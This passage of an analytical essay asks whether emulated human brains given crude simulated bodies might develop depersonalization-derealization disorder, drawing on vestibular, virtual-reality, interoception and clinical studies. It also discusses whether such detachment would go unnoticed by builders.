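It's also unclear how closely the altered state in the tank is related to depersonalization. Hruby and colleagues set out to study altered states of consciousness, and a person can lose track of their body's edges without feeling detached from it. Future flotation studies could settle this simply by giving participants the Cambridge scale before and after floating.

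### Warm water in the ear

Caloric stimulation, the treatment in which the leg amputees had water put in an ear, creates a conflict between the senses. The water changes the temperature of the fluid in a nearby balance canal, which makes the fluid move. This movement signals to the brain that the head is turning, while signals from the muscles and joints indicate that the head is still.

Sang and colleagues used this procedure in a study described in *Personality changes in patients with vestibular dysfunction*, a review. They gave a 28-item questionnaire about depersonalization and derealization to 50 patients with inner ear disorders and 121 healthy people. The patients had more symptoms, and more severe ones. Caloric stimulation then caused symptoms that the healthy people did not otherwise have, while the symptoms it caused in patients were much like their existing ones.

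This result is more useful than the difference between patients and healthy people, which could have come from the stress of living with dizziness, because here people without any illness felt unreal when their balance signals were wrong. *Anxiety Changes Depersonalization and Derealization Symptoms in Vestibular Patients* summarises Sang and colleagues' explanation that false balance signals give a misleading sense of the body's orientation in space, which conflicts with the other senses and makes the person's dealings with the world start to seem unreal.

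However, the questionnaire includes items such as "feeling as if walking on shifting ground" and trouble concentrating, which almost any dizzy person would report whether or not the world seemed unreal to them. To find out how much of the increase is just dizziness, researchers would have to compare caloric stimulation with something else that makes people feel equally sick, such as an unpleasant drink.

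*Vestibular Versus Cochlear Stimulation on the Relief of Phantom Pain* reports on 125 people who had lost fingers and so were not entirely healthy. Their depersonalization and derealization symptom scores rose after caloric stimulation and after spinning in a chair, but hardly changed after sounds were played into the ear. This difference makes it less likely that the participants were only responding to being tested. None of them complained of discomfort from the symptoms.

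The leg amputees studied by Aranda-Moreno and colleagues had *fewer* symptoms after similar balance stimulation. The difference may be because the leg amputees had more room to improve. About four in five of them said beforehand that their bodies felt strange, compared with about half of the finger amputees. The finger study also needs some caution because its reported correlation of −0.97 between the change in pain and the change in feelings of unreality after spinning is implausibly strong for two sets of subjective ratings.

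People may adapt to false balance signals. *Anxiety Changes Depersonalization and Derealization Symptoms in Vestibular Patients* reports that when the balance organ on one side suddenly fails, feelings of unreality occur in the acute phase but decrease over the following months. *Influence of Visual and Vestibular Hypersensitivity on Derealization and Depersonalization* adds that Sang and colleagues' patients with recent balance problems scored higher for these feelings than those with past problems. It also found that patients with chronic dizziness reported more feelings of unreality during their past spells of vertigo. This is encouraging for an emulation whose simulated inner ear had a constant error, since its brain could learn to correct for it, but a changing error might be much harder to get used to.

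Virtual reality produces a milder version of the same conflict. Someone who sits still while flying over a virtual landscape sees motion that their balance organs don't detect. Lundin and colleagues give this mismatch as the main explanation for the nausea headsets cause, and it may also explain some of the feelings of unreality.

People probably differ in how much such conflicts affect them. *Role of Inner Ear in Self and Environment Perception* describes an experiment by Thür and colleagues that used the full-body illusion, in which synchronised sight and touch make a healthy person identify with a virtual figure. They added a conflict between what participants saw and the pull of gravity. The results suggested that the sense of self depends partly on how much weight a person gives each sense. Two emulated people in identical simulated bodies might therefore react quite differently.

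### A virtual body that pulses with the heart

A few experiments have used the participant's heartbeat in these illusions. In 2013, Aspell, Heydrich and colleagues had people watch their own bodies from behind through a headset, with a flashing outline around the body. People identified more strongly with the body they saw, and felt that they were located closer to it, when the flashes were in time with their heartbeat than when they were out of time. Suzuki, Seth and colleagues found that same year that a virtual hand felt more like the participant's own when its colour pulsed in time with their heartbeat.

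These results are some of the best evidence that signals from the heart contribute to the feeling of owning a body. In both experiments, only the image's timing differed between conditions, so the brain must have compared the image with signals from inside the body.

These experiments are weaker evidence about depersonalization. Flashes out of time with the heart failed to strengthen the illusion, which is very different from making a person's real body feel foreign. Both teams studied ownership and location, so a participant could have felt little ownership of the virtual hand while their own hand felt entirely normal. To connect this research with DPDR, someone would have to show people the mistimed flashes for much longer and ask whether they felt detached afterwards.

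### Whether bad pictures make the world feel unreal

People with derealization often describe the world as flat, faded or foggy, which sounds like a problem with vision. If it were, builders could prevent it by improving an emulation's simulated vision.

People notice poor images. In *UnReal?*, Drori, Bar-Tal and colleagues (2020) put 15 healthy people in a virtual apartment and gave them up to ten seconds to look for a teddy bear. The participants then rated how real the room had felt, from 0 to 100. The researchers altered one aspect of the scene in 140 of the 200 trials, using four sizes of change, from small to large.

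| Change to the apartment | No change | Smallest step | Largest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy picture | 79 | 23 | 10 |
| Room stretched sideways | 79 | 33 | 14 |
| Viewpoint raised | 75 | 43 | 10 |
| Viewpoint lowered | 76 | 55 | 6 |
| Room narrowed | 77 | 73 | 10 |
| Room tilted | 77 | 71 | 44 |

The steps are on different scales, so we can't conclude from the table that grain matters more than tilt. Only the raised and lowered viewpoints are comparable, and the smallest rise reduced the ratings more than an equal drop did. Drori and colleagues suggest this is because people are used to seeing the world from lower down when they sit or lie. If they are right, a scene feels unreal when it differs from what the brain has learned to expect, and image quality matters only because everyday vision isn't grainy.

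Everybody knew that the apartment was a computer simulation, but most of them still rated it as fairly real (second column). A few gave it very low ratings. This supports the earlier point that a person can know that a table is simulated and still find it solid.

But rating a room as unreal is not derealization. Someone who calls a grainy picture unrealistic is judging the picture, and presumably doesn't feel detached from the world. The participants also saw the clean version repeatedly, which made the grain stand out. If they had seen only the grainy version for a week, they might hardly have noticed the grain.

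Kusztor, Mulay and colleagues (2025), in *Lifting the veil*, instead asked whether people who currently feel more unreal also judge pictures differently. In one experiment, the researchers made some photographs paler or more colourful, or changed their contrast, and 200 people rated how real each photograph looked compared with their everyday experience. In another, 125 people moved a slider until each photograph matched their everyday experience. Afterwards, everyone reported their current symptoms on the Cambridge scale.

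People with more symptoms did not respond differently to pale pictures, as they should have if derealization made the world look less colourful. A Bayes factor is the ratio of how well two hypotheses predict the data. In the rating experiment, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of symptoms by about 1,359 to 1 for colour and 131 to 1 for contrast. In the slider experiment, the ratios were about 16 to 1 and 15 to 1. Whatever their symptoms, people on average chose pictures 17% more colourful and 11% higher in contrast than the originals.

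The first two ratios are less decisive than they look, because they count against a hypothesis that combines several effects. Under that hypothesis, symptoms could change how people respond to colour or contrast, and could also make every picture look slightly less real. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that almost all of the evidence is against a changed response to colour or contrast. The data are close to neutral on whether symptoms make every picture look less real, though the estimated ratings are slightly lower for people with more symptoms. Kusztor and colleagues had said in advance that lower ratings for all pictures would suggest that derealization depends on how people judge their experience, not on what they see.

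Kusztor and colleagues conclude that reports of a faded world probably reflect how people interpret their experience and not a change in perception. That may be right, but the experiments can't establish it, because if everything looks faded to someone, the photographs on the screen look faded too, and the two distortions may cancel out. The researchers discuss this problem and say the study was not meant to measure changes in perception directly. When they looked only at the three questions about visual symptoms, the evidence from the slider task became weak, with ratios between 2 to 1 and 3 to 1. The participants were also online volunteers, not a clinical sample, and only about 15% of them scored 60 or more out of 220 for current symptoms, a threshold the researchers based on patients' scores.

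Taken with the *Skyrim* trial, this makes it unlikely that poor image quality alone causes derealization. An emulated person with grainy vision might well complain that the world looked fake, and a sharper picture would probably fix that. But if the world looked sharp and still felt distant, higher resolution would be unlikely to help.

### The real body under the headset

None of these experiments tested a body whose organs send no signals or do not respond, which is the case that most concerns us. When a dragon attacks a player in *Skyrim*, the player's real heart speeds up and the brain senses the change. A headset replaces what people see, and water in the ear disrupts one sense, but the lungs, gut and arteries keep working as usual. Even in the 2013 studies, people only saw a mismatched heartbeat, while their real hearts continued to send correct signals.

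Most of the exposures also lasted between a few minutes and an hour, which could bias the results in either direction. Users with longer sessions had more symptoms, which suggests that the effect builds up. But newer users also had more symptoms, and patients with a damaged inner ear often improve over months, which suggests that people adapt. An emulation that felt unreal in its first hour might feel normal after a month, or it might feel much more unreal.

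Volunteers can also leave an experiment, for instance by taking off a headset if they feel ill, and ethics committees insist on this. A five-minute illusion at a museum can be fun partly because it is short. In the simulation by Saini and colleagues, the agent silences its body because no ordinary response would help, so an experiment that volunteers can easily leave omits one of the most important conditions in their theory.

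Researchers could approximate an unresponsive body with beta blockers, which limit how much the heart speeds up during a fright. People could take either a placebo or a beta blocker that barely enters the brain, then play a frightening game in a headset. Comparing Cambridge scale scores between the drug and placebo conditions would show whether a heart that hardly reacts makes the experience feel less real.

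## What poor bodily input would mean for an emulated brain

When a beta blocker wears off, the volunteer's heart responds normally again, but an emulated person would have only the heart that the builders had programmed, for as long as the emulation ran. The quality of that heart would depend partly on what emulation researchers think a body is for.

### How much of a body emulation researchers want

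Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, splits the software into a brain emulator, a body simulator and an environment simulator. The body simulator tracks the body's state, turns the brain's motor signals into movement and sends sensory signals back. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulated brain could run for a short time with hardly any body, but a human mind would need one in the long run. Their evidence is that people deprived of sensation or movement seem to develop intellectual and perceptual problems within a few days. Those people still had their internal organs, so this evidence bears more on losing contact with the outside world than on losing the organs.

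The roadmap describes two standards for a simulated body. An "adequate" body gives the emulation enough information of the right kind to function and act, while a "convincing" body feels almost or exactly like the original. An emulated person could have DPDR in a body that was only adequate, since many of the New York patients felt unreal but functioned well enough to hold full-time jobs. Researchers may settle for the lower standard, since Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, asks only for "an adequate virtual or real embodiment".

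Sandberg came closer to predicting emotional numbing in an interview with Gizmodo. He said that butterflies in the stomach help signal nervousness to the brain, and that leaving them out "would change how it feels to be scared as an emulation", though he added that this might sometimes be a good thing. He expected fairly crude bodies to be good enough in most respects, without simulating every inch of intestine. But he warned that a simulation can behave well and still not give the right "feel".

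Zanichelli and colleagues set out two views of how closely the simulated body must resemble the original. On one view, it must be very similar, because people's skills fit the size and weight of their limbs, and their temperament depends on their body chemistry. A generic body might leave an emulated pianist unable to play. On the other view, a working feedback loop with the environment should be enough if the brain can adapt, because personality and long-term memories are in the brain, while moods and hormone levels fluctuate. People can also lose limbs and organs without becoming someone else.

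This debate is mainly about identity, which DPDR leaves intact. Patients keep their memories and know who they are. So even if the second view is right about identity, we would still know little about whether the emulated person would feel real. If the simulated body could never produce a pounding heart, the effect on the person's moods would last.

Some philosophers argue that brain and body are too intertwined for a bodiless mind to make sense. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, point out that maps of the body and the senses extend even into brain areas involved in planning and memory. They also cite the theory that people understand abstract ideas through physical ones, as when prices "go up". They conclude that an uploaded person would still need a body, though not necessarily a human one. In 2011, Evan Thompson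 and Diego Cosmelli made a similar argument about the brain-in-a-vat thought experiment. To keep the brain working normally, the vat would have to do so much of what a body does that it would amount to a substitute body.

These arguments do not rule out emulation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) argues that if consciousness depends on bodily regulation, the builders should also simulate the body, its surroundings and the control loops between them, with the right timing. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) thinks supplying a body would be "a small roadblock at most" for anyone who could already copy a whole brain. He lists perceptual inputs, motor outputs and some objects to interact with, and he may be right about those. Signals from the organs could be harder to supply, because nobody knows which of them matter.

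Linssen and Lemmens also write that a poor connection to an artificial body "ruins the sense of presence", especially if there is a delay. But by presence they mean the feeling of being where the artificial body is, and their evidence comes from people using robots and virtual bodies. When the illusion fails, these people notice the real room they are sitting in, whereas an emulated person would have no other surroundings to notice.

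None of these authors predicts depersonalization. The idea that a crude body would cause it is an inference from clinical research.

### Virtual worms, flies and fish

Researchers have begun to connect models of small nervous systems to simulated bodies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, as of September 2025, models of the worm *C. elegans* could reproduce basic behaviours in a closed loop, in which the nervous system moves the body, the body affects its surroundings, and the nervous system receives the results as input. Models of young zebrafish could turn to follow a moving scene, as real fish do. Models of the whole fly brain could predict how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, but these models usually had no body.

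In that summary, the feedback comes from movement and the outside world, not from internal organs. The most detailed simulated fly bodies also lack feedback from organs. Wang-Chen and colleagues, and separately Vaxenberg and colleagues, built theirs in MuJoCo, a physics engine. These bodies can provide joint angles, contact with the ground and visual input, but they consist of rigid outer parts with no heart or gut.

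Leaving out organs could affect an emulation's behaviour. A real fly stops eating partly because receptors in its stretched gut signal that it is full, and a virtual fly without a gut would lack this signal. Adding organs should take less data and computing power than modelling the brain, according to *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018), but would still require substantial research.

We could not learn from a virtual fly whether a crude body makes the world feel unreal, even if the fly had a complete set of organs. Flies cannot describe their experience, and they probably cannot recognize that a sense of strangeness is only a feeling, which is part of depersonalization. *The case for emulating insect brains* suggests that an emulated insect might have some form of consciousness, and cites integrated information theory in support. This is surprising, because the theory's main proponents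 think a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness, whatever it simulated.

The usual tests of these models would not detect a feeling of unreality either. One benchmark gives a model ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 zebrafish neurons and scores its prediction of the next 30 seconds. A proposed test, the "embodied Turing test", would check whether a virtual animal behaves just like a real one. A person with DPDR would probably pass a human version of that test, since most patients behave normally.

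*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses another approach, in which researchers train a model on recordings of an animal's brain activity and behaviour and then give it a virtual body. Researchers might learn even less from such a model about the effects of a poor virtual body, because it could learn to imitate normal activity without reproducing the processes that a lack of bodily signals would disturb.

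Animal models could still test part of the proposed mechanism. Researchers could give a virtual animal a heart that never responds to the animal's brain and see whether the brain model gradually gives the heart's signals less weight. The model would need to be able to learn, and ideally it would include neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that change how nerve cells respond. Most current models leave these chemicals out.

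### The four faults compared

The human evidence suggests that missing, thin, mismatched and unresponsive bodily signals have different effects. The last column of the table is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Fault | Nearest human case | What it suggests for an emulation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Spinal cord injury at the neck | The affected parts of the body feel strange, but the world mostly does not | Moderate if some signals are missing, very low if all are |
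| Thin | Cochlear implants | Odd sensations that become useful with practice | Low, because the implants replace hearing, not signals from the organs |
| Mismatched | Inner ear disease, or water in the ear | Feelings of unreality that start quickly and may fade if the error stays the same | Moderate for a passing episode, low for a lasting disorder |
| Unresponsive | Pure autonomic failure | Slightly weaker emotions, and perhaps a brain that learns to discount the signals | Low |

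**Missing signals** could be hard to avoid in an early emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that if the builders copied only the brain and attached a generic spinal cord, the two might take months of subjective time to adapt to each other, and the simulated body would be practically paralysed until then. They point out that people with spinal injuries keep their identities. The patients in Rome also did not usually seem to feel that the world was unreal, but none of them had lost all contact with their organs.

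Sandberg's low-resolution body would produce **thin signals**. Zanichelli and colleagues compare embodiment to a cochlear implant, which turns sound into electrical stimulation of the hearing nerve. The implant uses about twenty electrodes in place of thousands of sensory cells, yet many users learn to understand speech with it. This is encouraging, but a person can understand a voice and still find it robotic. The implant's signal, though coarse, also changes when the user speaks or turns towards a sound. On Gatus and colleagues' account, thin signals might still be a problem, because sight and hearing could drown out a vague sense of the body.

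**Mismatched signals** could come from a slow computer. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run more slowly than real brains if computing power is scarce. Suppose a brain runs at a tenth of normal speed while its simulated heart beats 70 times a minute in real time. To the emulated person, the heart would seem to beat 700 times a minute. The builders could slow the simulated body and its surroundings to match, but they could not slow the physical world around a robot body, where a dropped cup would still fall at its usual speed.

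**Unresponsive signals** could result from misusing excellent data. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that recordings from the nerves of living people could help researchers check a body model, and that sensory recordings would let them give several versions of an emulation identical input. This seems sensible for a test of a few minutes, but an emulation left on recorded input for weeks would have a body that never reacted to the emulation's thoughts or actions.

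### A heart that always beats 70 times a minute

Suppose an emulated man is about to take an oral exam. His brain signals for a faster pulse and expects to sense 110 beats a minute, as it would have in his old body. But the simulated heart always sends a signal of 70. If the expectation and the signal each have a variance of 25, as in the earlier heart rate example, his brain estimates 90, which leaves an error of 20.

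In the earlier one-channel version of Saini and colleagues' model, the brain silences the signal when the error exceeds about 9 if silencing is already a habit, or about 19 if the brain has never dissociated. The man's error is above both thresholds, but only slightly above the second.

The table compares his heart with some others, using the lower threshold.

| What the simulated heart does | Brain's estimate | Error | Does the brain silence the signal? |
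|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 70 | 90 | 20 | Yes |
| Rises immediately, but only to 95 | 102.5 | 7.5 | No |
| Rises to 95 after silencing has begun | 109 | 14 | Yes, the silencing continues |
| Drops to 60 | 85 | 25 | Yes |

The heart that rises immediately to 95 beats per minute is crude, since it is 15 short of the rate the brain signaled for. But in this illustration, a little over half of the expected rise is enough to prevent silencing if it comes immediately. A late response has to be more accurate, because once silencing has begun, the heart must reach about 101 before the brain starts to use its signal again.

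A single stuck organ might matter less than this suggests. Saini and colleagues' agent has seven bodily channels and can only silence them all at once, so it would have to give up six good signals to get rid of a bad one. If we extend the illustration to seven channels and the other six match the brain's expectations, an error of 20 in one channel is no longer enough to trigger silencing, though the same error in two channels would be.

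As before, silencing might not make the man feel numb, because his brain would then estimate his heart rate at about 108 beats a minute, close to what it expected. To explain a feeling of unreality, we would need something like Seth and colleagues' account of presence.

The man would presumably have other stressful days, and his brain could learn from them. Suppose each estimate becomes his brain's expectation for the next stressful event, a learning rule invented for illustration that is not part of the published model. If his brain used the signal normally, its expectation would fall from 110 to 90 after one event and to 80 after two, and the error would soon be too small to matter. If his brain silenced the signal, its expectation would fall only to 108 and then 106, because a brain learns little from a signal it ignores. With the paper's starting values for habit, the silencing would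 still stop after about seven events, so in this version it delays adaptation but doesn't prevent it.

Adaptation might lead to a kind of numbness. If the simulated heart always beat 70 times a minute, a fully adapted brain would expect that rate even during an exam. There would be no prediction error, but the emulated person wouldn't feel their heart pound either. If part of being afraid is feeling the body react, they would feel less afraid than before, and might well complain that their emotions had faded. People with pure autonomic failure are in roughly this position, and their emotions seem only subtly impaired, which suggests that the effect would be mild.

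### Reasons to doubt the prediction

Linssen and Lemmens think that the brain adapts to new bodies quickly and without effort. When people steer a robot and see through its camera, they soon feel as if they are where the robot is. If someone threatens the robot, for instance by holding it over a cliff, the operator's skin conductance changes as if the operator were in danger. But the operators keep their own organs, including the sweat glands that produce this reaction, so the experiment shows only that people can adapt to a new viewpoint. An emulated person would have to adapt to new organs as well.

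To adapt, an emulation would also need a brain model that can learn. Sandberg and Bostrom write that if the connections between its nerve cells could not change, an emulation would probably be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories. Such an emulation could not get used to a bad body or form a lasting habit of silencing bodily signals, so its reaction in the first few hours might continue.

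Memories of the old body might protect an emulated adult for a while, as they may protect people with autonomic failure. But those memories would also cause the mismatch in the exam example, since the man's brain expects 110 beats a minute only because his old heart used to speed up. Linssen and Lemmens mention that an emulation might be grown from a simulated embryo. Such an emulation would have no old body to miss, but it would also have no memories of normal bodily reactions to draw on.

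The brain model itself could also cause the numbness. Mandelbaum points out that a wiring diagram of the brain leaves out neuromodulators, which can change the basic behaviour of nerve cells and switch whole circuits on or off. An emulation without them might have no motivation and perhaps no desires. Sandberg and Bostrom, who count more than 200 neuromodulators, agree that modelling them is probably crucial because they affect mood and consciousness. Most current models omit neuromodulation, and this omission seems at least as likely as a badly simulated heart to make an early emulation numb.

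Mandelbaum also takes seriously the theory that consciousness requires the specific biology of the brain. If that is true, an emulation on an ordinary computer couldn't feel anything, including a sense of unreality, though it might still answer a questionnaire as a patient with the disorder would.

An emulated person's situation could also distress them. Linssen and Lemmens note that anyone with access to the computer could erase, alter or copy an uploaded person. They also suggest that a body with few ways to act on the world could cause a kind of claustrophobia. Such distress might trigger DPDR even in someone with an excellent simulated body.

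Emulation would make it easier to separate some of these causes. The builders could start two copies of a brain from the same moment, give one a crude body and the other a better one, and tell both the same things about their situation. If both felt equally numb, the crude body would probably not be the cause. If only the copy in the crude body felt numb, the body would be the cause, though the numbness might come from fear of being in such a body rather than from weak signals from the organs. *The case for emulating insect brains* warns that people could too easily dismiss a human emulation as nonhuman and subject it to experiments that cause suffering. Deliberately giving a copy of someone a bad body could be such an experiment.

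### Design choices that might lower the risk

Nobody has tested how a simulated body affects feelings of unreality. Advice for people building one therefore has to be inferred from studies of patients and healthy volunteers, and from a model whose parameters do not come from patient data.

The most important inference is that the simulated body should respond to the brain's commands. When the emulated brain signals for a faster pulse, the pulse should quicken promptly, even if by the wrong amount. The same goes for breathing, blood pressure and sweating. A rough heart model that speeds up during a fright is probably safer for long-term use than a perfect recording of a real heart. However, people with autonomic failure seem to cope fairly well with bodies that hardly respond, which weakens the evidence for this.

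It may also help if several organs respond together. If the brain silences all its bodily signals at once, as in Saini and colleagues' model, a few good channels could keep a bad one from being silenced. Rough simulations of the heart, lungs and stomach might then be better than an excellent simulation of the heart alone.

None of this should need much computing power compared with the brain. The spinal cord has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so Sandberg and Bostrom consider the extra computation negligible. They estimate that the body's chemistry involves roughly 2,000 to 2,500 compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer. Sandberg told Gizmodo that the harder part is finding out what controls the production of these chemicals.

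If errors are unavoidable, constant ones are probably better than changing ones. People with inner ear damage can adapt to it, and changing an emulation's simulated balance organs every week might keep undoing a similar adaptation, even if each change was meant as an improvement.

The first days may need special care, because the emulated person would have had no chance to adapt. The builders could start the person in calm, familiar surroundings and avoid anything frightening until they had checked that the simulated heart and lungs responded. They could also let the person pause a session or ask for changes to the body. If Saini and colleagues are right, having something useful to do might prevent some episodes.

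Sandberg guesses that new emulations will spend an "inordinate time" fine-tuning their bodies. This could help if a quick adjustment fixed the problem. But therapists who treat DPDR try to stop patients from constantly checking how unreal they feel, and an emulated person who can adjust their own heartbeat might find it very hard to stop.

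## Whether chronic detachment could go unnoticed

An emulated person who kept adjusting their own heartbeat would have noticed that something felt wrong, but the people running the emulation might still think everything was fine. We know much more about how other people overlook DPDR than about how sufferers overlook it in themselves, because nearly all research on it involves patients who already knew something had changed.

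### Where the figure of 7 to 12 years comes from

Specialists often write that DPDR takes 7 to 12 years to diagnose, but four publications that give this figure all depend on the same two studies, the London and Mainz case series. Hunter, Charlton and David (2017) cite both studies in *Depersonalisation and derealisation*, a guide for doctors, and write that patients typically wait that long. Hallett, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ten misconceptions*, cite that guide and call the figure an average. Wong, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring client and clinician experiences of cognitive behavioural therapy for depersonalisation-derealisation disorder*, and Dilkes and colleagues also rely on the two case series.

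The 7 presumably comes from the Mainz study, which found that symptoms had begun an average of 7.6 years before patients visited one particular clinic. The study did not measure how long they waited for a diagnosis. According to Michal and colleagues, patients typically came for a second opinion on their diagnosis and treatment, so some had probably already received the right diagnosis.

The 12-year figure presumably comes from the London series. The abstract of *Depersonalisation disorder* gives the average age at onset and describes the illness as chronic, but does not mention a delay in diagnosis. Perhaps the 12 years are also the time since onset. Counting time since onset as the delay would give almost 16 years for the New York series. The true delay could well be long, since none of the three series includes people who never found a specialist, but the range of 7 to 12 years is only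 a rough guess.

There is better evidence that doctors rarely diagnose DPDR at all. Michal and colleagues cite a German health insurer's records, in which only 0.007% of members had a DPDR diagnosis in 2006. Surveys suggest a rate of about 1%, roughly 140 times higher. Some of the gap must have other causes, because questionnaires can overcount and many people never see a doctor about feeling unreal. But even if the survey rate were five times too high and only half of those affected saw a doctor, doctors would still see about 14 times as many cases as they diagnosed.

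### Doctors notice an illness but give it another name

Most of the Mainz patients (92.7%) had already consulted a doctor or psychotherapist about feeling unreal. In the previous year, 20.2% had stayed in a psychiatric hospital, compared with 4.3% of the depressed patients. So other people generally knew these patients were ill, even if they did not know what the illness was.

Michal and colleagues write that many clinicians are unfamiliar with DPDR and either treat the unreality as a side effect of depression or anxiety, even when it has lasted all day for years, or mistake it for psychosis. Hallett and colleagues, who work at Britain's only national specialist service for the disorder, report that doctors had repeatedly told some of the service's clients that their symptoms came from stress and would go away by themselves.

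These mistakes are understandable. Only 21 of the 223 Mainz patients had no other psychiatric disorder, so a diagnosis of depression would usually have been right but incomplete. Among the depressed patients in the study, those who were more depressed also tended to feel more unreal (correlation 0.46). A doctor who mostly sees such patients might reasonably expect both problems to improve together. The correlation among patients with DPDR was only 0.25, though this may partly be because nearly all of them had severe depersonalization.

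Patients can also mislead doctors about the cause. Many suspect a brain tumour or an eye disease and first see a neurologist or an eye specialist. *A Case Report of Primary Derealization Disorder* (Mirjat, Kamran and colleagues, 2024) describes a 24-year-old man in Pakistan whom neurologists and eye specialists referred to a psychiatrist. He had complained of blackish discoloration in his vision for two years and of surroundings that seemed unreal for a year and a half. If an emulated person made the same complaint, the builders might spend months looking for a fault in the simulated eyes.

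Other patients say nothing because they fear seeming mad or making the symptoms worse by talking about them. One patient who contributed to the guide by Hunter and colleagues kept the condition secret for years, then found that most people were unimpressed when they heard about it.

### What other people can see

The same patient remembered that, at the worst point, "I would laugh or cry but feel nothing". We usually judge people's feelings by their faces, voices and words, so a friend would have had little reason to suspect numbness. Wong and colleagues interviewed seven therapy clients, one of whom described people with the disorder as "normal, functioning people".

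Mental performance can look normal too. Hunter and colleagues write that patients often complain of poor memory and concentration but typically show no clear deficit on formal tests. JM, the patient in the tapping experiment, scored 23 out of 30 on a short test of planning, working memory and self-control, while the five healthy men averaged 27. Sedeño and colleagues report no significant difference, but JM scored lower than every control, so a modest problem is quite possible.

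About half of Wong and colleagues' clients had trouble remembering what they had discussed in therapy. A test that takes a few minutes might miss this difficulty. Their memories might instead work normally but feel so distant that they seem unreliable.

The disorder often becomes noticeable over longer periods. The Mainz patients rated the disruption to their work at 7.9 out of 10 and to their social lives at 8.1, both slightly worse than the depressed patients' ratings. Only a third had jobs, although 61% had qualified for university. Their average age was 31, and some were probably still studying. They had sought out a specialist clinic, so milder cases may be much easier to hide. Someone who met one of these patients for an hour might see nothing unusual, but a partner or employer would have many more chances to notice.

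### Whether the sufferer could fail to notice

Someone who had never noticed their own detachment could not meet the diagnostic criteria and would have no reason to visit a clinic. Of the Mainz patients, 97.3% wanted advice about feeling unreal. This sample is good evidence that detachment is unpleasant for people who seek help, but it can't show how many people are detached without knowing it.

Surveys outside clinics do not solve the problem, because people can only report feelings they have noticed. In the British birth cohort, about 5% of 12-year-olds, most of whom had presumably never seen a specialist, said they had at least sometimes felt that the world was unreal, like a stage set.

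A person might fail to notice because they have no normal state to remember. Spiegel writes that the disorder can begin in early or middle childhood. A child who has always seen the world as if through glass may assume that everyone sees it that way. But some of the New York patients had felt unreal for as long as they could remember and still realised that this was unusual. They may have learned it by hearing other people describe ordinary feeling, or by recognising their own experience in a description of the disorder. We don't know how many people never make that comparison.

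People might also stop noticing the feeling, as they do a constant hum. Patients show little sign of this, and many still want help after a decade or more. However, anyone who had fully adapted would not have volunteered for the research. Wong and colleagues' interviews suggest that people can partly adapt. One client had never expected to get below "a certain baseline of being chronically dissociative". Another had thought the disorder was sometimes good for them, until therapy helped them see that it was blocking pleasant emotions as well as unpleasant ones. Both knew they were detached, but people with similar attitudes might not mention it unless someone asked.

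People who have trouble identifying their feelings may not notice that those feelings have faded. JM may be an example. He complained about his body but not his emotions, yet he scored lower than five healthy men on the parts of an empathy questionnaire about feeling compassion and seeing other people's points of view. Sedeño and colleagues suggest that his extreme bodily sensations may have drawn his attention away from his emotional problems. If so, he could still report those problems when asked specific questions. Nobody had tested him before he fell ill, however, so he may always have been less compassionate than these men.

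### Concern for others and moral judgement

Sedeño and colleagues summarise earlier studies that gave patients the Empathy Quotient, a self-report questionnaire. Patients scored lower overall, mainly because they reported understanding social situations less intuitively and using social skills less spontaneously. They did as well as healthy people at tasks such as judging someone's feelings from a picture of their eyes. So patients may be able to work out what others feel but find that it no longer comes naturally. Their questionnaire scores could also be too low, since people who feel cut off from everyone may underrate their social skills.

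Reduced empathy would be more worrying if it changed what people thought was right. Sedeño and colleagues' experiment with JM included a small test of this. After each scene of people hurting each other or doing something harmless, JM and the healthy men also rated how bad the person who did it was, how inappropriate the action was and how severely they would punish it.

When the harm was deliberate, JM's answers to these questions did not differ significantly from the other men's. So he apparently condemned the harm about as much as the controls did, although he felt less concern for the victims. This is only a hint, because the study had one patient and five controls, and JM's answers about harmless actions also complicate the picture. He often misjudged whether those actions were intentional and rated them as more inappropriate than the controls did, perhaps because the scenes were more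 ambiguous.

The experiment can't show whether JM's values had changed. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same people's moral choices before and after they became depersonalized. Numbness alone does not show that someone's values have changed. A numb father may still get up at night for his crying baby because he thinks he should. If he is also distressed that he feels no love, he evidently still cares about loving his child.

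### Why an emulated person's reports might fail

A newly started emulation of an adult would be well placed to notice detachment. It would remember how coffee, music and its own hands had felt in its old body, and from its point of view the change would be sudden. It would resemble a patient who can name the night the detachment began more than a person who has felt unreal since childhood.

The comparison might not be perfect, because DPDR can also affect memory. An emulated woman might remember crying at her wedding but feel as if it had happened to someone else. She could then know that she used to have strong feelings but be unable to recall what they were like. Even so, she would probably realise that something was missing.

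An emulation's builders might never learn that she felt detached if they judged her only by her work, because nothing in her job would require her to mention it. She might write software, answer questions politely and do as well on memory tests as she did before the scan. A patient with DPDR might do all of that too, at least for a while.

Even if an emulated woman told her builders that she felt detached, they might expect her to feel strange. They would probably have warned her about it, and might reasonably tell her she needed time to adjust. Doctors make much the same mistake when they blame persistent symptoms on stress. She might make it herself and wait for an improvement that never came. Nobody knows how long a normal adjustment takes for an emulation, so neither she nor the builders would know when to start worrying.

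She might also stay silent out of fear. Human patients hide their symptoms because they don't want others to think them mad. An emulated person might worry that if she complained, the builders would pause her, alter her brain model or replace her with an earlier copy. Those consequences would be much more serious than being thought mad, and she could not go to another clinic. Some emulated people might instead exaggerate their symptoms to get a better body.

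Chronic detachment could also go unnoticed in copies made from a saved emulation. Suppose the builders run an emulation for a year, save it and start new copies from that point. If the original became detached during the year, each copy would wake up detached and feel no sudden change. Its memories of biological life would be at least a year old, and it might no longer expect to feel normal. The copies would also describe the same experience, which could make detachment look normal for emulated people.

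Over several rounds of copying, the builders might select for detachment while believing that they were selecting for stability. They would want to copy an emulation that worked steadily and rarely complained, and a numb person who had given up on improvement might fit that description better than one who was still frightened and asking for help.

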